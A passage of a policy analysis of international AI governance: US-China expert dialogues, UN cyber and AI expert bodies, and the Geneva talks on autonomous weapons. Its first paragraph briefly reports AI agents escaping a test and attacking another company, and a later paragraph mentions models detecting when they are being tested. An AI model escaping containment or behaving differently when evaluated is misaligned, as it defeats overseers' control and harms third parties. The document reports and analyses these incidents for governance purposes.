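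OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, so the incident cannot explain the agreement in May. It may have made a channel for emergencies more urgent by September, and Xiao uses it to argue for communication in a crisis. She adds that a Chinese open-source model reportedly helped to contain the agents. She had already proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents on 12 May, before the attack, but governments might not have accepted the idea without it.

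Summit dates explain much of the timing of these steps. Biden and Xi endorsed talks at one summit and issued their nuclear statement at another, and in 2026 the announcements came in the weeks when Trump and Xi met. Hass observed that Trump and Xi knew in May that they would meet again in September, and would not have announced a dialogue unless they wanted to show some progress by then. This gave their officials a deadline, but Geneva shows that a deadline can produce a meeting that is not necessarily useful. The summit schedule does not explain why the leaders chose AI, except that a promise to talk commits them to little. According to CBS News, the September summit produced no major breakthrough.

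The leaders' interests are harder to read. In a single interview in May, Trump said he wanted guardrails and also expressed doubts about them. He was reluctant to add any in September, then announced some in November. KJZZ notes that he was by then under pressure over technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its lead in technology. This fits Trump's behaviour better than a change of mind does.

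Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold the talks.

### What track two contributed

The four tests favour track two less for the 2026 dialogue than for the nuclear statement. Experts did propose something like an incident channel in time. Besides Xiao, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called on 14 May for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning between the two countries. That left four months for the idea to reach officials before September.

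But too many people had the idea of an emergency channel for anyone to trace it to a particular dialogue. By July the American analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism", and MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested that each side contact the other in urgent situations. An official could also have thought of a channel without help, since the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline during the Cold War. Bessent was already talking about best practices in May, so experts who recommended exchanging them in July were following him.

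Xiao's proposal of 3 September is more distinctive. She wanted to begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which the governments could later build into something more formal. The governments have not yet said who will staff the channel. If it eventually takes this form, that will be better evidence of her influence than the decision to have a channel.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the same Tsinghua centre, proposed in May that China and the United States extend their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Six months later Trump, Xi and Putin met and signed a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They could easily have added a sentence about AI, but none of the reported points includes one, so the proposal does not seem to have succeeded. Perhaps nobody with influence took the idea to the leaders,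 or one of them objected.

Participants also differ in how much influence they claim for the dialogues. The anonymous American in Thailand credits track two with putting AI on the agenda for 2023. Brookings says only that its discretion helped to prepare a path for official talks. Edelman is more modest still. He told the Brookings podcast that track two can never claim more access than official talks and that he hopes it contributes better ideas. All three accounts come from people or organisations involved in the dialogues, and none names an official who acted on what they learned. Xiao, who knows the dialogue from the Chinese side, thinks the main obstacles to official talks are political and that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions.

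Her view fits the record best. Track two probably made it easier for officials to find subjects and wording that the other side could accept, and it kept some Americans and Chinese in practice at talking to each other while their governments were not. New capabilities and the leaders' meetings better explain why the official talks began in 2026. A memo from one of the dialogues in a government archive, or a retired official who remembered using one, could show that the experts had more influence than this. Without such evidence, the strongest claims about the experts' influence are supported only by their own accounts.

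## International scientific reports and United Nations expert bodies

Multilateral expert bodies leave more of a public record than private dialogues do, because governments vote on them, publish their reports and sometimes explain their objections. They draw in doubtful governments by asking for a little at a time. A government nominates an expert, comments on drafts, and decides only at the end whether to endorse the result. By taking part, it can argue against passages it dislikes instead of leaving the text to others, and it can still refuse to endorse the final version.

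The best precedent is the series of United Nations groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity. American, Russian and Chinese experts in these groups agreed on three reports between 2010 and 2015, then failed to agree on a fourth.

### How the cyber experts reached agreement

Russia first brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. Henriksen (2019) recounts in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* that the first group, with 15 members, could not agree on a report. The second group produced a short one in 2010, after the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Russia's operations against Georgia in 2008 had made governments more nervous. Its members admitted that states were developing the technology for war and espionage and had no shared idea of acceptable behaviour, but they agreed on little else.

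The third group got much further. Wolter, its German member, describes its work in *The UN Takes a Big Step Forward on Cybersecurity*. The 15 experts came from the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten other states, including India, Egypt and Belarus, and met for a week at a time in August 2012, January 2013 and June 2013. China and Russia had proposed a ban on "information weapons" in 2011. During the meetings their experts accepted that the same software can have legitimate and malicious uses, which makes a ban practically impossible to verify. They agreed to start with confidence-building measures, such as exchanging national policies and setting up crisis channels.

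The experts also agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. The United States had taken this position since 2011, while China had stressed how hard the law would be to apply. The experts reached agreement partly by omitting contested points. Most of them were willing to say that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, also applies. Russia accepted this, but China thought it premature and feared that it would encourage a rush to build cyberweapons, so the report does not mention it. The experts also did not specify when a cyberattack is serious enough to justify self-defence.

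Wolter considers progress in official talks "critical" to the group's success. While the experts were finishing their report, the United States was negotiating with Russia over three kinds of crisis channel, including a hotline between the White House and the Kremlin, and with China over a working group. The experts agreed on their text on 7 June 2013, ten days before Presidents Obama and Putin announced the Russian deal, so the negotiations helped before the deal was public. Here official talks seem to have made the experts' work easier, whereas organisers of unofficial talks usually hope for the reverse.

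Twenty states took part in the next group, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). In 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms, by the count in Hurel's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. One of them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes it, is that states should protect their own critical infrastructure. To get round China's objection on the law of war, the experts listed the core principles of humanitarian law (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) without naming the law itself.

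### Why the 2017 round failed

The fifth group had 25 members and met in four week-long sessions between August 2016 and June 2017. The dispute that ended it concerned only paragraph 34 of the draft, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists the three disputed additions: a state's right to respond to another state's wrongful acts, its right to self-defence, and international humanitarian law.

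Cuba objected openly, and China and Russia apparently did too. The Cuban expert said the draft would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations" and let powerful states punish anyone they chose to accuse of an attack.

The American expert, Michele Markoff, rejected the final draft for the opposite reason. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she complained that the draft did not address these bodies of law clearly enough. She thought publishing a report with no clear position on them would be destabilising, since states that refused to affirm the law seemed to believe they could do as they liked.

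Cuba had a weak legal case. Henriksen points out that the 2015 group had already accepted that the whole Charter applies, including its right to self-defence. The Cipher Brief also dismisses the objection, and explains it more plausibly by Russia and China's fear that the United States would use the text to justify retaliation. Chinese officials said privately that they were reluctant to commit on the law while their cyber capabilities were behind America's. China could easily reason the same way about limits on frontier AI.

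But the Americans had little to gain from the paragraph. The Charter bound every member of the group whether or not the experts repeated it, and the United States did not need the group's permission to defend itself. By insisting on it, Markoff lost the parts on which the experts had agreed. She wrote that the group had reached common understandings on how to carry out the voluntary norms and on confidence-building measures, and that this work had been "in vain". A body on AI could avoid this outcome by publishing agreed chapters separately, so that a dispute over one chapter does not block a usable procedure for reporting incidents.

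### From 25 states to all of them

As cybersecurity became more important, many states outside the group disliked leaving it to a few members who negotiated in secret. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. Russia's created a working group open to every state and passed by 119 votes to 46, while the United States' created a new group of governmental experts and passed by 138 to 12 (Mráz and Filipová, 2026, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*). The United Nations has 193 members, so at least 64 voted for both. Many governments evidently wanted the talks to continue and did not much mind whose proposal they supported.

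The UN's open working group and its new expert group both reached consensus in 2021, although Henriksen had expected the collapse of 2017 to push states towards regional agreements among like-minded countries. On 12 March all UN members reaffirmed the existing framework in the open working group, according to The Strategist's *Six years in the making* (2021). The new expert group followed with its own report. This group had 25 members, like the one that failed in 2017, as Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* notes, so size alone cannot explain the earlier failure.

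A second open working group ran from 2021 to 2025, and its members first argued over who could attend. In the earlier group, states had kept most companies and civil society organisations out of the formal sessions. Under the eventual compromise, any state could still block an organisation without having to explain why, but the chair encouraged governments to use this power sparingly. In July 2025 all the members agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent Global Mechanism, so governments no longer have to vote every few years on whether to continue the talks. Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* describes its format as a plenary every year, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years.

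States weakened the text to reach consensus. The 2025 report does not mention humanitarian law. States also declined to adopt a checklist for carrying out the norms, because several thought that one list could not suit every country. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, welcomes the agreement as a breakthrough but finds "meaningful language watered down". Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) raises similar concerns about what states gave up for consensus.

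### Four ways to organise expertise on AI

The cyber experts worked for their governments, and any one of them could block a report. The main bodies on AI have mostly tried to avoid that veto.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it, and the second edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Singer and Munga, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Its advisory panel has one member nominated by each of 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content, so a government's nominee could dispute a finding but not remove it.

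The United States commented on the 2026 report but declined to back it. In a group that needs consensus, an American refusal would have stopped publication, as one helped to do in 2017. Here the experts published anyway, and the United States could comment on the evidence without the conclusions being quotable as American policy. This is convenient for a sceptical government, but it also means the report puts little pressure on that government afterwards.

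The General Assembly set up two more bodies in August 2025 under a single resolution. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions, selected after a search across 140 countries. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven fields, from the economy to child safety. Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. At a private discussion later that month, experts thought the panel and the safety report were converging on many of the same risks. This agreement would be stronger confirmation if Bengio did not both lead the safety report and co-chair the panel.

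The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting of all UN members with companies, academics and civil society. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", in which participants compare experience and discuss the panel's findings without drafting a treaty. A government can attend and state its views without having to agree to anything.

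The Singapore Consensus is narrower. Singapore organised scientific conferences on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a list of research priorities. The first list covered assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling them after release. The second added a fourth area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The steering committee includes Americans and Chinese, among them Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who also took part in the meetings of scientists described earlier.

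| Body | Who asked for it | Experts | Role of states | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | More than 100 independent contributors | Nominate advisers and comment; no veto over the content | A review of the evidence |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | 40 members from all UN regions | Receive the report in plenary | Annual reports, with no policy recommendations in the first |
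| Global Dialogue | The General Assembly | No fixed group; scientists attend alongside governments, companies and civil society | Speak, but do not negotiate | Discussion |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore, as organiser | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Officials contribute as individuals | Research priorities and advice on managing AI agents |

### What Geneva could offer

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the United States represented at working level. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups had ranked safety first, so the organisers had to offer governments help with capacity-building as well as warnings about safety.

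The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, tried to meet the governments' demand. According to Graylin and colleagues, he promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. But the General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so even its meetings rely on voluntary contributions and existing staff. It could offer very little to governments that came to Geneva seeking computing power.

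The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one meeting left, in New York in May 2027, unless the General Assembly extends it. At the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants called the Geneva meeting a partial success, and more than one thought it was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract. All agreed that any multilateral forum would do better if the United States took part seriously.

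### Many members or definite content

In any of these bodies, organisers have to choose between including many states and producing something specific. Camelli and de Mooij argue for broad membership. By one count they cite, 118 countries have no part in the other international initiatives on AI governance. The OECD or the G7 group of rich democracies can agree on technical standards faster, but only the United Nations can bring every government together with the companies that build AI. States are also unlikely to accept a testing rule that a few allies wrote without them.

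The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) most clearly illustrates the case for specific content, because it proposes work that engineers could start immediately. It calls for studies that measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's ability to make a biological weapon. It also asks developers to test what an open-weight model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, and calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

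The document reached this level of detail even though its contributors came from rival states. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed alongside staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which is under US export restrictions. Officials from British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the US federal government. Everyone contributed as an individual, so no government had to accept the document's contents. The contributors call it a scientific consensus, "not a policy document".

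Group size only partly explains why texts are vague. A group of 15 states agreed on a cyber report in 2013, a group of 25 failed to in 2017, and in 2021 both a group of 25 and one open to all UN members succeeded. The 2017 group was trying to settle how a state may respond to an attacker, the question its members most disagreed about. The group open to all states succeeded partly because it could reaffirm a framework that smaller groups had already written. This suggests having a few experts write something definite first, then having a larger body adopt as much of it as it can.

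AI lacks the second half of that sequence. The scientists in Singapore have specific proposals but no authority over policy. The UN panel has a mandate from every state but made no recommendations in its first report. The Dialogue includes every state but does not negotiate. All three could therefore discuss a proposal for testing retrained models without anyone formally asking a government to adopt it.

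Camelli and de Mooij want to close this gap with a "roadmap" that governments would develop over the first two Dialogues. One annex would set out a common way of testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure rules for developers. The plan is sensible in principle, but it requires a body that does not negotiate to produce a text that governments can negotiate. It also assumes that the United States would discuss global rules that Trump has publicly rejected. As a modest first step, the panel could describe which tests work and how well, without recommending a policy, and leave each government to decide whether to require them.

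### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has offered another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Xi promoted it that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. The organisation is independent of the United Nations but invokes the principles of the UN Charter.

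On one reading, it gives countries that Western forums have left out a way to take part. Its reported founders include Laos, Cuba and Venezuela, which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. Graylin notes that its programme of training and access to computing power and data closely matches what Guterres wants his fund to provide. If the two worked together, a country could get help from both.

On the other reading, the organisation is a rival forum. China could use it to set technical standards and make members dependent on Chinese technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. The absence of Western democracies would then be deliberate. Graylin thinks this reading is right about China's intentions, but that the first is right about what the organisation will do. He wants Western governments to seek observer status and help write its standards for testing models.

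Neither reading fits the membership perfectly. Participants in the July discussion noted that few African states had signed, although many would benefit from cheap training and computing power. Some participants thought the organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments. A closed rival bloc should also require some loyalty from its members, yet Kazakhstan, reportedly a founder, had joined the American-led Pax Silica only weeks before. Countries like Kazakhstan seem to be seeking benefits from both sides, much as many states voted for both cyber resolutions in 2018.

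The organisation's first work programme will show more about it than its founding speeches. Courses for officials would not compete with anyone, but technical standards that only Chinese products meet would divide the members from everyone else. A shared project may also be possible. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly linked to the United Nations. David Edelman heard the same comparison informally in Geneva, but he told Brookings' podcast that a single body for AI was a "tall order". He thought that international organisations might find it even harder than governments to keep up with the technology.

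### Has participation changed what states do?

The evidence from cybersecurity is discouraging. *The UN GGE is dead*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the UN expert groups because their rules were not binding, nobody punished violations, and their wording meant too little. The Cipher Brief concluded in 2017 that no state was ready to accept limits on its own activities. Wolter gives a more positive example, in which the United States and Germany exchanged cyberdefence policy papers with Russia, as the experts' 2013 report recommends. But the American exchange took place in 2012, so the experts were endorsing something governments already did.

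The clearest change is a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, to which the members of the open working group agreed in 2022 that each state should add names. Most states have since done so, and the directory's managers have run a first "ping" test to check that the details are correct. Although answering an accusation during a crisis is harder than answering a test message, the directory has, as far as is publicly known, got further than the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents. The project may have survived the dispute over the law of war because sharing contact details requires no agreement on that law.

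The AI bodies are too new to judge firmly, but there are some reasons to doubt that they will have much effect. The scientists in Singapore observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, better evidence will not change much unless developers also have stronger incentives to use what they already know. American participation has also had no visible effect on federal policy. Four months after the safety report came out, Trump's order of June 2026 kept early access to frontier models voluntary, and in November he again ruled out global regulation.

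Participants in the July discussion said that three categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and influence how people in China track risks. The participants were anonymous and did not name a particular law. China has no general AI law, so they may have meant regulations or standards. The categories are also broad enough that Chinese officials could have thought of them independently. A Chinese rule that copied a specific test from one of the reports would be stronger evidence of the reports' influence.

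The US state of California provides better evidence. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, includes public reporting provisions that cover four categories of risk, and according to Tanner and colleagues these provisions draw on the International AI Safety Report and the state's own study. California enacted the law in September 2025, so it can only have drawn on the report's first edition, not the later one that the US government declined to back. Even so, a report with no legal force has helped to shape legal duties for American companies.

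## Expert dialogue on military AI and autonomous weapons

The International AI Safety Report was able to influence a Californian law partly because its authors could draw on published evidence about commercial models. Armies publish far less about their weapons, and experts who know how a weapon works are usually not allowed to say. States have nevertheless discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two years.

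Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Simple versions are old. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'?*, that an anti-personnel mine is an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. A drone with AI can search for targets and attack one that nobody chose in advance.

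### Secrecy, advantage and software

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Investigators concluded from the wreckage that the drone contained a commercial Nvidia chip and an AI system, and could operate without parts for remote piloting, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which relies on reporting by The New York Times. Its operators had apparently programmed it to fly to the area, where the software picked the petrol station.

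The wreckage would have revealed much less if the drone had carried a radio link. The same chip can run a program that waits for an operator's approval or one that does not, and an army can switch between them with a software update. An inspector who examined the drone before the attack could not be sure which program it would use. Even after the Ukrainian findings, Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* reported in August that nobody had confirmed the existence of weapons that select and attack people without human involvement.

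Autonomy also offers an immediate advantage in battle. If a person has to approve every strike, the drone needs a connection to that person, which the enemy can jam. A drone that can finish its attack alone does not have this weakness. A rule requiring approval would therefore put an army at a disadvantage as soon as it took effect, whereas a rule on testing a chatbot might only delay a product.

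Officers cannot easily share what they know about safety problems with each other. An AI company can publish its model's mistakes and then correct them, but if an army admits that its drone confuses tractors with armoured vehicles under certain conditions, its enemy will try to create those conditions.

Much military AI falls outside the Geneva talks because a person formally approves the attack. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Rabechault and Zamora that the agenda was "very narrow", and pointed to software that proposes targets. In the war with Iran, he said, the Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. If officers spent ten minutes checking each one, a day's targets would take almost 170 hours. With fewer officers or less time, approval can become the "rubber stamp" that de Roucy-Rochegonde worries about, even if the weapons are not autonomous.

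Experts also lack common terms. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement", while France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones. The UN's disarmament research institute has announced a forum on military AI that will define terms such as autonomy and safety in a lexicon and write voluntary guidelines for companies, according to a UN News report that kolaking reposted as *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*.

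### The expert group in Geneva

The main official forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began there in 2014, and a group of governmental experts first met in 2017.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote if no party openly objects. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all parties. Because each can block a text it dislikes, they have a reason to attend and risk little by doing so.

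Sceptical governments have done more in the group than block proposals. An Indian diplomat chaired it for its first two years. In 2018, China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these weapons narrowly, requiring among other conditions that nobody can stop them once they have started, so the ban might not cover any weapon an army would want. Under that definition, China could support a ban and keep developing military AI.

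In 2023 the parties asked the group to work out the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and non-binding texts. When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, the Dutch chair reminded delegates that they had 30 hours of meetings left, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a campaigner's account in OhmyNews. On the last day the parties met behind closed doors until three in the morning and agreed on a report.

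The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the agreement a significant breakthrough but finds it unclear which components the definition covers. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The new wording covers components "operating together". The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third system attack, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Governments might then have to review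 the legality of equipment that nobody designed as part of a weapon.

Delegates had good reasons to argue over word order. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the report has "the specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate objected that a group might then be anyone who fits a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons. A system that chose whom to attack within that group could fall outside the rules. A campaigner writing in OhmyNews adds that a farmer with a rucksack and a long tool might also fit such a profile.

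Another dispute concerned the change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Egypt's delegate feared that the new order would let a state claim to comply by fitting a machine with a safety device. The sceptics on this clause were the United States and its allies Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which favoured the new order. China sided with Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil in preferring the old one. Ireland and Norway still secured a sentence requiring people to judge which measures the law demands and to carry them out, however they exercise control. For example, a commander might have to limit where and for how long a drone can search for targets.

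The group reached consensus by cutting parts of its text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also no longer refers to international law as a whole, only to the law of war. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, adds that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

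The loss of predictability matters most to engineers, because they can test how often a system does what its designers expect, while a duty to exercise "judgment" is harder to test. Even so, the Russian and American governments accepted a definition and the principle that complying with the law requires human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating one.

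### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Those negotiations were meant to start at the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed them, and 70 of the 128 parties had declared their support. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

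Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last two days. On Thursday evening, the main parts of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon, the parties considered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then one without that presumption. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen still had the parties "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been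 removed.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for stronger rules, so he is not neutral. But Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing The Guardian, also describes Russia as leading the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Americans still resisted a binding treaty. They told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in Shenzhen that week, but they evidently did not think this discussion made a new law necessary.

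Other positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law, but also reports that European states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. A government can be open to a protocol while preferring a voluntary text, and some governments may have changed their positions during the week.

The mandate has some value. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and may recommend making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The weapons conference kept the talks going by removing almost everything that a state could object to, whereas the cyber experts of 2017 insisted on a disputed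 paragraph and ended up with no report.

Russia had little reason to refuse that bargain, since it can object again in 2028. If it had blocked even the word "elaborate", the majority would have had a strong case for leaving at once and writing a treaty elsewhere.

### Summits without a veto

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The summits cover all military AI, including the targeting software that the Geneva group leaves out. Each government chooses whether to endorse the closing text, so none can block it, but governments that refuse face no consequences.

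About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text, a general call for responsible use. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Israel attended without endorsing. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, since governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

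A change in American policy explains Washington's refusal to endorse the A Coruña principles better than the texts' growing detail does. The principles were voluntary and fairly mild, and the Biden administration had endorsed the Seoul text and promoted one of its own. Support did fall as the texts became more detailed, and the detail may have put some governments off.

American officials launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the Hague summit. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The Americans left this out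 of the version that other states endorsed in November 2023, a year before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima.

The summits also produced an expert commission. The Dutch government announced the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023, with Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, as chair. Its members are specialists and former officials who do not speak for governments. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argues that armies should build legal and ethical limits into systems from the start, since a commander in the field cannot add them later. A year after the report, the governments negotiating in Geneva dropped the commission's main idea when they removed design and development from their own text.

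### The General Assembly and the American vote

In the General Assembly a majority can adopt a resolution over any state's objection. Its disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023.

| Vote in the disarmament committee | For | Against | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | For | Against |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | For | Against |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | Against | Against |

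India also voted against the first resolution because it wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. China and Israel abstained. The 2024 resolution provided for consultations in New York the following year, open to every UN member. In 2025 the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution. The American reversal followed a change of president, and no expert finding about the weapons explains it.

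In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement quoted in Anews. The ICRC gave only the total, which does not show how the United States voted. Campaigners can fairly call this an overwhelming majority but not a growing one, because the total is almost the same as in 2023.

The vote in New York overstates support for a treaty, because a government can vote for an "instrument" there and still say in Geneva that it prefers a voluntary code to binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

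In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted summits on military AI, also sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general. It asked states for their views on the opportunities and risks. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

### Talking to Russian experts

Russia objects in all these forums, so unofficial contact with its experts could be especially useful. There is little public record of such contact on military AI since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and no dialogue is documented nearly as well as the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, with their known hosts, regular sessions and published results. Private meetings may well have happened, but there is no good public evidence of what they covered or whether any official used them.

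Unofficial contact on subjects other than AI has continued. In April 2023 Richard Haass and other former American officials met the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in New York to discuss possible ways to end the war in Ukraine, NBC News reported that July. Some of them briefed the White House afterwards. The meeting was track 1.5 because a serving minister took part. It shows that Russia will use such a channel when the subject matters enough to it.

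Russian scholars also face risks that Chinese scholars at a Tsinghua meeting do not. Russia closed the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in April 2022. In 2024 it declared the whole organisation "undesirable", so Russians who take part in its work can be prosecuted. A Western host therefore has to consider whether an invitation could harm the guest. The UN institute's new forum might be safer, because a Russian academic can explain attending a UN meeting more easily than a private meeting with former Pentagon officials.

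The Geneva conference suggests what experts might learn from such a dialogue. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. He may have said this as a tactic, but if it was true, he could not have accepted any version of the text that other delegates were spending their nights rewording. A Russian expert with contacts in the foreign or defence ministry could have warned them months earlier. Experts could also ask whether Moscow objects to every legal limit or mainly to limits on the drones it is using in Ukraine.

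### Waiting for the sceptics or leaving them behind

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called for taking the issue elsewhere (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Its complaint about consensus is understandable, since 70 parties had wanted negotiations and a few prevented them. Any deal under the convention's rules will probably reflect the lowest common denominator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

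Supporters of consensus reply that a treaty on autonomous weapons needs the states that build them, because a ban signed by a country such as Costa Rica would not change how wars are fought. The convention's members have also agreed on a real prohibition by consensus. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. However, few generals thought they needed such lasers, while many think they need drones that resist jamming.

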